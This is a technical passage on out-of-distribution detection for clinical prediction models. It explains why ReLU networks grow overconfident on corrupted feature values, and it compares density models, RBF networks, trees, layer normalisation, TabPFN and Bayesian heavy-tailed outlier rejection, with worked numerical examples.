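A density model can fail even at this easy task. One variational autoencoder designed for mixed types of data scored 50.0%, 50.0% and 50.1% on eICU. One possible cause is that the software standardised each batch of test records with that batch's own mean and standard deviation, which would cancel any factor shared by all the records and leave the detector with clean data. It is unclear whether this happened in the benchmark, but anyone using such a detector should standardise test records with only the training data's mean and standard deviation.

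### Distances inside a network

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores for the MLP and ResNet use the network's internal representation of a record, typically the values in its last hidden layer. In a ReLU network's final linear region, this representation has the form

$$h(x) = Ax + b$$

As feature $d$ grows, $h$ moves in a straight line along column $d$ of $A$. The Mahalanobis distance then keeps growing, provided the column isn't zero and the covariance matrix gives weight to that direction. If all the units that use the feature have switched off, $h$ doesn't change and no distance computed from $h$ can reveal the fault.

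ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, has a different weakness. It adds a distance to the energy score:

$$s(x) = c\,\lVert h_\perp(x) \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

$h_\perp$ is the part of the representation outside the main directions of the training data, and $c$ is a positive constant that puts the two terms on a similar scale. When a feature is scaled up, the first term usually rises in proportion to the factor, but the largest logit may rise too, which lowers the score. Suppose the first term rises by 3 for each unit of the factor. If the largest logit rises by only 2, the score rises and the fault becomes easier to detect as it gets worse, but if the logit rises by 4, the score falls and the fault looks increasingly normal.

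This could explain why ViM stays near chance on the MLP. Its average could combine features on which it is nearly perfect with others on which it is nearly always wrong. On the ResNet, the distance term presumably grew faster for most features. Which term grows faster can also change when a network is retrained. On MIMIC-IV, ViM on the MLP averaged 66.6% at factor 1,000, with a spread of about 15 percentage points.

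Nearest-neighbour distance improved only from 60.3% to 70.9% on the MLP. Detectors of this kind often scale every internal representation to length 1 before comparing them. If the benchmark did this, it removed most of the information about magnitude. As the corruption factor grows, the direction of $h$ approaches that of column $d$ of $A$ (or the opposite direction, for a negative value). The distance to the neighbours therefore levels off, and detection depends on whether that direction is unusual.

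A modified Mahalanobis score also loses some of the signal because it subtracts the distance to the centre of all the training data from the distance to the nearest class, and two large distances can partly cancel. On the eICU ResNet, it reached only 51.7%, 59.8% and 78.7% for the three factors.

Measuring distance in the original features avoids these problems, but it treats features the model ignores the same as features it uses. *General OOD detection via model-aware and subspace-aware variable priority* criticizes nearest-neighbour distance, LOF and similar scores for this. If a blood-glucose value is absurd but the mortality model barely uses it, an alarm is no evidence that the prediction is unreliable. The hospital may still want the alarm, because someone else may use the value.

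### Unnormalised images

Some classifiers have a density built in, so that their own predictions become cautious far from the training data. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, designed one that works as follows:

1. A neural network, the encoder, converts the input into a short internal representation $h$.
2. For each class $c$, a normalising flow estimates the density $q_c(h)$ of that class's training data.
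3. The model multiplies this density by $N_c$, the number of training examples in the class. The result acts as a count of imaginary examples seen at this point.
4. It adds 1 to the count of every class and converts the counts into probabilities.

With $C$ classes, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1 + N_c\,q_c(h)}{C + \sum_k N_k\,q_k(h)}$$

Suppose a familiar patient gets a count of 50 for survival and 0 for death. Adding 1 to each count gives a survival probability of 51/52, or 0.98. If a false heart rate moves the representation far from all the training data, both counts approach 0 and the probability approaches 0.5. A density must integrate to 1, so the model can't assign a high density everywhere.

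Charpentier and colleagues tested this with a mistake that is easy to make in practice. Image classifiers commonly expect pixel values between 0 and 1, but image files store them from 0 to 255. The researchers skipped the conversion, which is the same as multiplying every feature by 255. They used images from outside the training data and also tested such images at the normal scale to show the effect of the scaling.

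They reported the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), which also has a maximum of 100%. Random guessing would score the share of inputs that count as positive, here the in-distribution ones, so the figures are not comparable with AUROCs. The table shows how well confidence-based detection worked for simple convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 when the unfamiliar inputs were pictures of house numbers. The prior networks, a design by Malinin and Gales, were trained on random noise to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs.

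| Classifier | AUC-PR, normal scale | AUC-PR, pixels × 255 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MC dropout | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| Prior network, original training | 59.3 | 17.8 |
| Prior network, revised training | 67.1 | 17.8 |
| Posterior Network | 72.8 | 100.0 |

MC dropout and Posterior Network detected house numbers equally well at the normal scale. After the scaling, Posterior Network detected them perfectly, while MC dropout's detection collapsed. Posterior Network's result varied with the encoder, however. With VGG16, a larger image network, its detection of the scaled pictures reached 91.4% using confidence and 99.3% using the total count of imaginary examples.

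*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate class densities with a single density and extends the method to models that predict numbers. It proves that, for almost any input, the density approaches zero as all its features are multiplied by the same growing factor. The proof requires a ReLU encoder whose matrix in each linear region has independent rows, and a density with bounded derivatives.

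This guarantee doesn't automatically cover the hospital test, in which one feature grows. A matrix can have independent rows and still have a column of zeros:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

If this is the encoder's matrix in the final region, multiplying the third feature leaves the representation unchanged, so the count of imaginary examples doesn't fall. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for images, where a model trained to classify shapes will probably miss a change of colour.

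In the experiments with unnormalised CIFAR-10-style inputs, the new model had an AUC-PR of 93.7% using entropy and 94.9% using its count. Ensembles also did unexpectedly well when scored by disagreement between their members, which gave 89.2%, while the entropy of their average prediction gave only 25.3%. On Sensorless Drive, a table of measurements from electric motors, disagreement gave nearly 100% and entropy gave 27.2%.

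In the 2020 hospital tests, by contrast, disagreement within ordinary ensembles failed. One likely reason is that the hospital tests had two classes, while these experiments had about ten. Five networks that each favoured a class at random would all agree on one record in 16 with two classes, but on only one in 10,000 with ten. Scaling every feature at once may also have helped in these experiments, because it gives the networks more ways to differ.

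### Values that are too close to average

Distance from the mean has the opposite weakness because it treats an exactly average record as the most normal one possible. The one-feature formula also holds for factors below 1, and at a factor of 0.1 it gives an AUROC of 0.06. The distance is therefore nearly as misleading about shrunken values as confidence is about enlarged ones.

A monitor frozen at the training mean of 85, or software that replaced missing heart rates with that mean, would give every affected patient a standardised value of 0. Dividing a raw measurement by 10 doesn't normally do this. A heart rate of 80 would become 8, which is 5.1 standard deviations below the mean.

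Density models can also assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) found this in normalising flows trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the photographs. They traced the difference to the means and variances of the pixel values and to the curvature of the model's density. The pixel values of house numbers vary less and lie closer to the middle of the distribution. By the same reasoning, lowering a photograph's contrast should raise its likelihood, because it moves the pixel values towards their mean. For one simplified type of flow, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that house numbers would receive a higher likelihood whatever parameters the model had learned.

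*Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (Chauhan et al., 2022) examined a variational autoencoder trained on pictures of clothing. The model gave the highest likelihoods to pictures with many black pixels and the lowest to those with many grey ones, whereas some models favour grey values. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the model and its training data, so a tester should try moving values in both directions.

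Records in a region of high density can still be rare. Dividing each of 588 independent standardised features by 10 raises the log density of a typical record by about 291 nats, yet almost no real patient is that close to average on every feature. Density is highest around the mean, but that region is so small that it contains hardly any of the probability.

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) gives a similar account of the failure on images. A model's density can peak sharply around simple images even though the region around them contains negligible total probability. The proposed detector accepts an input only if its likelihood is high and the data around it can vary in many independent directions. However, *Resultant* (2024) reviews earlier explanations and describes the fundamental causes of the failure as unresolved.

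Zhang and colleagues (2021) prove that every detection method, however flexible, is powerless against some out-of-distribution data, so developers have to specify which kinds they want to detect. If a frozen monitor reports a heart rate of 85 for every patient, checking one record at a time may never reveal the fault, because 85 is a normal heart rate. A check across patients would reveal it quickly, since a whole ward is very unlikely to have exactly the same pulse.

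## Model designs whose confidence stops growing

In the final linear region of a ReLU network, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing as the heart rate increases. A designer can change the classifier so that this lead shrinks, stops growing or is outweighed by another quantity that grows faster, instead of adding a separate detector.

### Why extra training is not enough

The simplest attempt changes only how the network is trained. Hein and colleagues trained on one noise image for every real image and penalised high confidence on the noise images. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the variant that gave the highest confidence and penalised the confidence on that variant instead.

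Both versions cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on new noise images from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. When the researchers altered the noise to raise confidence as far as they could, confidence reached 98.5% with the simple version and 11.2% with the stronger one. The error rate on ordinary images hardly changed.

In a repeat of the scaling test on the strongly trained networks, the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on house numbers, but stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. It exceeded what any realistic fault would produce only on handwritten digits, where it was about $3 \times 10^{15}$. These are still ReLU networks, so the training can only delay the rise in confidence.

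### Units that respond only near the data

A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training records $x_l$:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l w_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

Each training record adds or subtracts evidence for class $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the record's influence fades with distance. Far from all the records, every logit approaches zero, so no class scores much higher than the others.

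Hein and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 specifies how far is far enough. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest training record, $K$ the number of classes and $A$ the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. Two logits can then differ by at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and every class probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

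With two classes, a single feature, $\gamma = 0.5$, $A = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives a distance of 4.13. If the standardized training heart rates lie between −3 and 3, confidence is at most 0.51 for any value above 7.13, or about 192 beats a minute. The false reading of 800 is well above that threshold.

With 588 features, the guarantee starts much further out. Two ordinary records with independent standardised features have an average squared distance of 1,176. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the network would treat every new patient as unfamiliar, so $\gamma$ has to be closer to 1/1,176, and the guarantee then begins at a distance of about 100. The false 800 is only about 59 from a typical training record, but each logit would still shrink to roughly a seventh of its size. A lead of 2 would become 0.29, and confidence would drop from 0.88 to 0.57.

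Hein and colleagues called getting a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem. Posterior Network and the Bayesian networks with infinitely many extra units are two later attempts to solve it.

### Trees

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and gives the same probability to all records that end up in the same group, or leaf. If its highest threshold for heart rate is 140, rates of 150, 800 and 8,000 all lead to the same prediction. The large sums of trees that many hospitals and banks use also have a finite number of thresholds, so their confidence stays constant once a feature's value passes its highest threshold.

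The training data determine whether that constant is high or low. If 40% of the patients with a heart rate above 140 died, a one-feature tree predicts survival with a confidence of 0.60 at a heart rate of 800, lower than its confidence for most ordinary patients. If 95% died, it predicts death with a confidence of 0.95. Trees can therefore fail a feature-scaling test, although their AUROC stops falling once the corrupted values have passed the last thresholds.

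The same flatness makes trees bad at extrapolating when an outcome keeps growing. *TabularMath* (2026) tested this with tables generated from arithmetic problems. Tree ensembles, which can't predict a number above the highest one in their training data, correctly answered at most 0.2% of the questions outside the training range.

### A class for everything else

A designer can also add a class meaning "none of these" and train it on unrelated data. But if the new class has the same kind of logit as the others, its logit is also a straight line in the final region. As the feature grows, one class will still end up with the largest logit, and it may not be the new one.

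Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solve this by squaring the values $h_j$ of the last hidden layer:

$$f_{\text{none}}(x) = \sum_j w_j\, h_j(x)^2 + b, \qquad w_j > 0$$

The added class's logit grows with the square of the scaling factor, while the ordinary logits grow in proportion to it. Here is the earlier network with two hidden units and an added class whose logit, with invented weights, is $f_{\text{none}} = 0.1(h_1^2 + h_2^2) - 5$. The patient again has a heart rate of 1 and a body temperature of 0.5, and the scaling factor multiplies only the heart rate.

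| Factor | Survival logit | Death logit | "None" logit | Most probable class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.5 | 2 | −4.7 | Survival |
| 10 | 10.5 | 20 | 6.0 | Death |
| 100 | 100.5 | 200 | 1,005 | None |

At a scaling factor of 10, the network still predicts death with 99.99% confidence. The new class becomes more probable than death only at about 21 standard deviations, or 405 beats a minute, so it would catch the false reading of 800 but miss an impossible reading of 390. Larger weights would catch smaller errors but might also reject real patients.

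Rashid and colleagues prove that in a ReLU network the new class eventually becomes the most probable for almost any input whose features all grow together. Their argument also covers a single growing feature if at least one unit in the last hidden layer keeps responding to it. For other kinds of network, they prove only that the confidence in a known class has a limit below 1, which could still be very high, such as 0.999.

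The method was tested on noise images multiplied by 10,000, with the threshold set to accept 95% of clean images as familiar. Across five image collections, the network with the squared logit accepted none of the noise images, while an ordinary network accepted at least 99.4% of them.

The plain "none" class averaged 20% on CIFAR-10, with an error of 20 points over five training runs. Those figures would match complete failure in one run and perfect results in the other four. On house numbers the average was 80%, which fits four failures out of five. Such split results would follow from the straight-line argument, since the fastest-growing logit can change from one training run to the next.

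Outlier exposure, which trains a model to give the ordinary classes equal probability on unrelated images, detected none of the enlarged noise on CIFAR-10. It failed for the same reason as Hein and colleagues' noise training.

A density model fitted to the network's internal values also caught all of the noise. But for CIFAR-10, it missed 38.0% of a set of more realistic unfamiliar images, while the squared logit missed 6.0%. Rashid and colleagues trained their extra class on 300,000 unrelated images, and a hospital would have to find or create a comparable set of unfamiliar records.

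### Layer normalisation

Many modern networks contain layers that rescale their internal values to a fixed size. Layer normalisation takes the $n$ values $u_j$ that a layer computes for one record, subtracts their mean $m$ and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\tilde u_j = \frac{u_j - m}{s}$$

This is the same formula as for standardising a feature, but the mean and standard deviation $s$ are calculated across the units of one layer for a single record. If a false heart rate makes all the values 100 times larger, $s$ also becomes 100 times larger, and the factor cancels.

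Suppose three units compute $2z$, 1 and $-z$ from the standardised heart rate $z$, and the lead for death is $3\tilde u_1 - 2$.

| $z$ | Before normalisation | After normalisation | Lead for death | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 1.07, 0.27, −1.34 | 1.21 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 20, 1, −10 | 1.32, −0.22, −1.10 | 1.95 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 200, 1, −100 | 1.33, −0.26, −1.07 | 2.00 | 0.88 |

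Confidence stops growing at 0.88, which is higher than the 0.77 for the clean record. A detector that used this confidence would still rank the corrupted record as safer.

Layer normalisation prevents confidence from approaching 1 without limit, as Rashid and colleagues say, but the ceiling can also be so high that it makes no practical difference. After normalisation, the vector of $n$ values always has length $\sqrt{n}$. With 64 units, if the two classes' weights differ by 0.5 for every unit, the lead can reach 32, which means a confidence of about $1 - 10^{-14}$.

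They also point out that batch normalisation, which looks similar, doesn't give this protection. It rescales values with statistics from the training data, so an enormous input stays enormous. The ResNet in the intensive-care benchmark used batch normalisation, and its confidence failed the feature-scaling test.

### What the 2025 theorem guarantees

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one normalisation layer anywhere in a network can keep its predictions bounded. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly training on one record changes the prediction for another:

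$$\Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

In a plain ReLU network, $\Theta(x, x)$ grows without limit as the input grows, and for some training sets so do the predictions. With layer normalisation, $\Theta(x, x)$ never exceeds a constant, so the average prediction over random initialisations stays within a bound that depends only on the network design and the training data.

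The printed formula for this limit contains an error. It grows with the square root of the largest training target, but multiplying all the targets by 100 multiplies the predictions by 100 and not by 10. Following the steps of the proof gives

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[f(x)]\right| \le \frac{n\, C \max|y|}{\lambda_{\min}}$$

for $n$ training records with targets $y$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix of the training records. The main claim survives, because the limit is still finite. But $\lambda_{\min}$ can't be larger than $C$, so the limit is at least $n$ times the largest target. With 20,000 patients and targets of 0 and 1, the theorem would permit a prediction of 20,000. Ziomek and colleagues say themselves that their bound covers the worst case and may not be tight.

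The theorem also requires an infinitely wide, fully connected network, gradient descent run until it converges, and a positive $\lambda_{\min}$. An extension covers almost all popular activation functions, including the GELU. The theorem concerns networks trained with squared error to predict a number, so it doesn't directly apply to a softmax classifier.

Once a network's weights are fixed, its output is bounded, because the normalisation layer fixes the size of the values those weights act on. This holds provided no shortcut carries values around the layer. The theorem adds that ordinary training keeps the bound finite for given data. Ziomek and colleagues show that this guarantee depends on training, because some weights fit the data equally well and still produce arbitrarily large outputs.

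The experiments used networks of ordinary size, with two hidden layers of 128 units. On three simple curves, the plain network's predictions continued the local trend in a straight line outside the training range, while the normalised networks' predictions soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation layer made little difference.

They then predicted a structural property of proteins from nine measurements, training on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and testing on larger ones. Normalised networks reached an $R^2$ of 0.50 on the larger proteins, compared with 0.31 for the plain network and 0.27 for XGBoost, a popular tree method. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.) On small proteins, all the methods scored between 0.58 and 0.61. XGBoost's predictions are bounded too, so boundedness alone can't explain why the normalised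 networks did better.

Normalisation also helped in a second experiment, in which networks estimated age from photographs of faces in an ethnic category missing from the training data. Both experiments measured prediction accuracy, and neither tested whether uncertainty rose. Ziomek and colleagues also warn that a bounded prediction can be wrong, for example when a linear trend continues beyond the training data.

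### A transformer and a cap on internal values

The intensive-care benchmark of Azizmalayeri and colleagues included an FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tabular data. It also tested ReAct, which caps a network's internal values before computing a score from the output. The table gives AUROCs on eICU as percentages.

| Network | Score | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
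| MLP | Confidence | 40.5 | 27.1 | 14.2 |
| MLP | ReAct | 45.0 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| ResNet | Confidence | 49.4 | 35.1 | 16.8 |
| ResNet | ReAct | 59.4 | 70.4 | 74.8 |
| FT-Transformer | Confidence | 50.9 | 55.8 | 71.3 |
| FT-Transformer | ReAct | 50.9 | 55.7 | 69.9 |
| FT-Transformer | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 79.5 | 87.5 |

The transformer's confidence falls as the scaling factor grows, but slowly. At factor 10 it detects the scaled inputs hardly better than guessing, and at every factor a distance computed inside the same network detects them better. On MIMIC-IV its confidence does even worse, scoring 48.4%, 49.6% and 62.9%.

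Azizmalayeri and colleagues credit the attention mechanism, which lets the network account for relationships between features. Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, is at least as plausible an explanation. The benchmark didn't include a transformer without layer normalisation, so its results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers also trained the three types of network on a toy problem with two features and mapped their confidence across the plane. The MLP and the ResNet became more confident with distance from the data. The transformer became more confident in some directions and less in others. The features behind an average AUROC of 71.3% may therefore include some for which the transformer's confidence still rises, and a hospital can't assume that heart rate isn't one of them.

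ReAct made the ResNet's misleading score useful. It also reduced the damage to the MLP's score, but that score stayed below chance and kept falling.

The network with two hidden units suggests why the effect of a cap depends on its value. With the heart rate multiplied by 100, $h_1$ is 100.5 and $h_2$ is 0. A cap of 2 reduces the logits to 2 for survival and 3 for death, giving a confidence of 0.73, below the clean record's 0.82. A cap of 3 gives logits of 3 and 5 and a confidence of 0.88, so the corrupted record again looks safer than the clean one. ReAct hardly affects the transformer, perhaps because normalisation already limits its internal values.

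### Models that read their examples at run time

A tabular foundation model needs no training on the hospital's table. It takes a set of labelled records, called the context, along with the new record, and predicts the new record's label in a single pass. TabPFN is the best-known model of this kind.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report from the company that develops the model, describes how it treats extreme inputs. The software makes several differently transformed copies of the table and combines the predictions from them. The transformations include ordinary standardisation, which preserves the size of a false value, and two that largely remove it:

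- Soft clipping squeezes large values towards a limit. With a limit of 10, one common formula, $z/\sqrt{1 + (z/10)^2}$, turns 3 into 2.9, the false 47.7 into 9.8 and 477 into 10.0.
- A quantile transformation replaces a value with its rank among the training values, so a heart rate of 800 typically becomes indistinguishable from the highest one in the context.

TabPFN-3 uses a form of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean. Its final classification step is a weighted vote, in which the predicted probability of death is the share of attention weight on context patients who died. An absurd heart rate can only redistribute this weight, but if nearly all of it goes to patients who died, the predicted probability of death is still close to 1.

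Prior Labs also offers experimental versions of TabPFN-3 for inputs outside the training range. The experimental classifier uses both untransformed data and data put through a "squashing" transformation, which apparently limits values to a maximum of 10. The company recommends these versions to users who want the model to extrapolate, which is a different aim from flagging the input.

Prior Labs' *Changelog* dates a newer release, TabPFN-3.5, to September 2026. It is now the default, according to tidymodels, a project that provides access to the model from the programming language R. TabPFN-3.5's preprocessing may differ from TabPFN-3's. According to the company's documentation, users don't need to scale features or remove outliers first. If they skip these steps, a false 800 can reach the model without anyone having looked at it.

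TabPFN can also follow a trend beyond the range of its training data when it predicts numbers. In *TabularMath*, version 2.5 had a median $R^2$ of 0.76 outside that range, the only positive median among the nine tabular methods. So giving a model labelled examples at run time doesn't by itself make its predictions level off.

### Confidence that returns to the starting point

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, use a simplified model to explain how confidence could fall far from the context. It starts with a prior probability $\pi_y$ for each class and adds the labels of the context records, weighted by their closeness to the new one:

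$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\alpha \pi_y + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = y]}{\alpha + \sum_i \beta(\lVert x - x_i \rVert)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the prior, not a scaling factor, and $\beta$ is a weight that shrinks to zero as distance increases. As a feature grows, all the weights approach zero, leaving only the prior. The formula resembles Posterior Network's imaginary counts but uses nearby records instead of a density.

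However, the prior can itself give a confident prediction. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the prior probability of death is 0.13, close to the share of deaths in the hospital data. If the nearby records have a total weight of 20 for death and 2 for survival, the model predicts death with a confidence of 0.88. At an absurd heart rate, the weights disappear and the model predicts survival with a confidence of 0.87, so the prediction reverses but the confidence hardly changes. With equal priors, confidence would have fallen to 0.5.

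Even when a model's confidence does fall on unfamiliar data, the reason can be harmless. Wu and colleagues tested TabPFN v2 on tables whose rows come from identifiable sources, such as different people. On one table of gestures, its median confidence was 0.98 for known classes from familiar sources, 0.51 for known classes from new sources, and 0.76 for a class missing from the context. A detector based on confidence would therefore flag known gestures from new people more often than an unknown gesture.

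The simplified model also doesn't describe every table. On three other tables, rows far from the context received higher confidence, and the AUROC of confidence for detecting unknown classes was between 13% and 23%. On two of those three, nearest-neighbour distance in the original features had an AUROC of 83% to 86%.

Wu and colleagues' method, CCD, removes one group of sources at a time from the context and scores that group's rows as if they were new. These scores show what to expect from ordinary rows from an unfamiliar source, and CCD uses them to adjust confidence and three distances before combining all four. Over 14 tables, CCD averaged an AUROC of 81.8%, compared with 56.6% for confidence alone and 74.4% for a tuned nearest-neighbour distance. The tables contain natural differences between sources and periods, not multiplied features, so these results don't show how TabPFN's confidence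 responds to a heart rate of 800.

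## What confidence should do when a value is absurd

All these designs treat rising confidence as a defect. Meijerink and colleagues, who observed it in their hospital test, also defended it. If a model has learned that risk rises linearly with body temperature, they consider it reasonable for the model to report an extremely high risk at 100 °C, even though no patient could have that temperature. They describe this tendency to generalise as both a strength and a limitation, and add that a hospital could arguably deal with abnormal values before they reach the model.

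The defence works well for values slightly beyond the training data. If no training patient had a temperature above 41 °C and a new patient has 42 °C, the predicted risk should go up. A model that fell back to the average risk at that point would be dangerous.

The argument depends on the learned relation, which sometimes stops being true at more extreme values. If a misplaced decimal point turned 37 °C into 3.7 °C, the same linear model would predict survival with near certainty, although severe hypothermia is also life-threatening.

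### True extremes and false records

The model in this example estimates the risk of patients whose temperature is actually 100 °C, but the hospital needs the risk of patients whose record reads 100 °C. The two risks can be completely different for absurd values, although they are almost the same for ordinary values because most ordinary readings are correct.

Distance from the training data doesn't show whether an extreme value is real or false. One man's heart really did briefly reach about 600 beats a minute. In the running example, his reading would be 34 standard deviations above the mean, and the false 800 would be 48. A cut-off at 480, the previous published maximum, would have rejected both.

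If the recorded values are false, the patients and their outcomes haven't changed, so a rise in confidence is unjustified. Suppose the one-feature logistic model from earlier gives exactly the right probabilities on clean data. If a fault multiplied every patient's standardised value by 1,000, the model would be nearly certain about almost every patient but right about only 54% of them.

### The tails decide

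Even for true values, the correct response depends on how the feature is distributed at its extremes. Suppose survival and death are equally common, and a feature $x$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, centred on 0 for survivors and on 1 for patients who die. Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{p(\text{death}\mid x)}{p(\text{survival}\mid x)} = x - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is a logistic regression, and here it is correct however extreme the value is. A value of 10 is very rare in both groups, but it is about 13,000 times more likely among patients who die, so the correct probability of death is 0.99993.

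Now replace the normal distributions with Student-t distributions with three degrees of freedom and the same centres. These look similar in the middle but have heavier tails, meaning that extreme values are much less rare. The odds of death become

$$\left(\frac{3 + x^2}{3 + (x-1)^2}\right)^2$$

For large $x$, the difference between $x$ and $x - 1$ hardly matters, so the odds return to 1.

| $x$ | Probability of death, normal | Probability of death, Student-t |
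| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99993 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

In the Student-t case, the probability peaks at 0.76, near $x = 2.3$, and every larger value is weaker evidence of death. Neither column involves faults. Both give exact answers, which differ because of the assumptions about the tails.

Data can help to choose between these two assumptions. Among 20,000 patients, about 43 values would lie more than 10 from the centre of their group under the Student-t distribution, and none would under the normal distribution. But the data provide no direct evidence about the tail beyond the most extreme training record, so the answer there comes from the model's design.

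When a hospital removes typing errors from its training data, it also removes useful examples. Patients whose absurd values are typing errors will die about as often as everyone else, so a flexible model could learn from them that such values mean little.

### Allowing for a fault

A more direct approach is to include the possibility of a fault in the model. Let $\pi_y$ be the probability of outcome $y$ given all the other features, $\theta$ the probability that $x$ is false, and $g(x)$ the density of false values. Assume for simplicity that, among patients with the same outcome, $x$ is unrelated to the other features. Then

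$$p(y \mid x, \text{other features}) = \frac{\pi_y\left[(1-\theta)\,p(x \mid y) + \theta\, g(x)\right]}{\sum_k \pi_k\left[(1-\theta)\,p(x \mid k) + \theta\, g(x)\right]}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $\theta\,g(x)$ leaves $x$ only in the ratios $p(x \mid y)/g(x)$. If these ratios shrink to zero for every outcome as $x$ grows, the expression tends to $\pi_y$. In that limit, the prediction depends only on the other features.

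This example uses the same two normal distributions, with a fault in one record per thousand. False values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 100, and the other features imply a 20% risk of death.

| $x$ | Risk of death, no faults possible | Risk of death, faults possible | Probability that $x$ is false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.00004 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.004 |
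| 5 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Up to a value of about 4, the model extrapolates as Meijerink and colleagues would want. Between 5 and 6, a fault becomes more likely than a true value, and the risk drops back to 20%. The exact fault rate matters little because the normal density falls so steeply. If faults were a hundred times rarer, the point at which a fault becomes more likely would move only from about 5.5 to 6.4.

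The result is more sensitive to the shape of $g$, which must have a heavier tail than the distribution of true values in every class. If a designer assumes that false heart rates never exceed 1,000, then $g(x) = 0$ for a reading of 8,000, and the model treats that reading as certainly real.

Faults must also be equally common in both outcome groups. If nurses measure the sickest patients most often, these patients may have more typing errors. If faults are twice as common among patients who die, the fault itself is evidence about the patient, so the odds of death double in the limit and the risk settles at 33% instead of 20%.

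The derivation also assumes that a false value carries no information about the true one, and feature-scaling corruption violates this assumption. Ignoring a false value is right only if the true one can't be recovered. If the only possible fault is an added zero, a recorded 800 must have been 80, and the best response is to divide by ten.

In the table, the model predicts death with a confidence of 0.53 at the ordinary value $x = 2$, and survival with a confidence of 0.80 at the faulty value $x = 10$. A tester who used confidence as the OOD score would count this increase as a failure, even though the model has handled the fault correctly. The table's last column is the score to use, because it rises towards 1 as the value becomes absurd.

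### Bayesian outlier rejection

Statisticians have studied when a model should discard an extreme observation for over sixty years. Gagnon (2021), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, traces the use of heavy tails for this purpose to Bruno de Finetti in 1961, and the formal theory to papers by Philip Dawid in 1973, Bruce Hill in 1974 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. O'Hagan's definition concerns observations $y_1, \ldots, y_{n+1}$ scattered around an unknown centre $\mu$. A model rejects outliers if

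$$p(\mu \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{n+1}) \to p(\mu \mid y_1, \ldots, y_n) \quad \text{as } y_{n+1} \to \infty$$

O'Hagan showed that a sufficiently extreme observation has no effect on the conclusion under Student-t distributions, but still affects it under normal distributions.

Suppose patients' true standardised values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor's errors do too. If the monitor reads 10, the best estimate of the true value is 5, and if it reads 100, the best estimate is 50. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, object to this sort of compromise because it conflicts with both sources of information. A true value of 50 is absurd for a patient and would mean the monitor was also off by 50.

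If the errors instead follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the estimates become about 0.4 and 0.04, so the model rejects the reading. If the patients' values follow the Student-t distribution and the errors are normal, the estimates are about 9.6 and 99.96, so the model accepts the reading almost completely. In both cases, the model attributes the extreme reading to the source with the heavier tail. Whether it should treat such a reading as real or as a recording error therefore depends on whether patients or monitors produce extreme values more often.

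Regression, which predicts an outcome from features, needs stronger conditions. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025) requires heavy-tailed errors, a prior density for the coefficients that decays exponentially, and a prior for the size of the errors with finite inverse moments. The last condition limits how much weight the prior gives to tiny errors. A Student-t distribution isn't quite enough for complete rejection when both the coefficients and the size of the errors are unknown. The paper also applies its proof technique to generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic regression. Neural networks are much more complicated, and O'Hagan and Pericchi warned in 2012 that the theory did not begin to cover the models in routine practical use.

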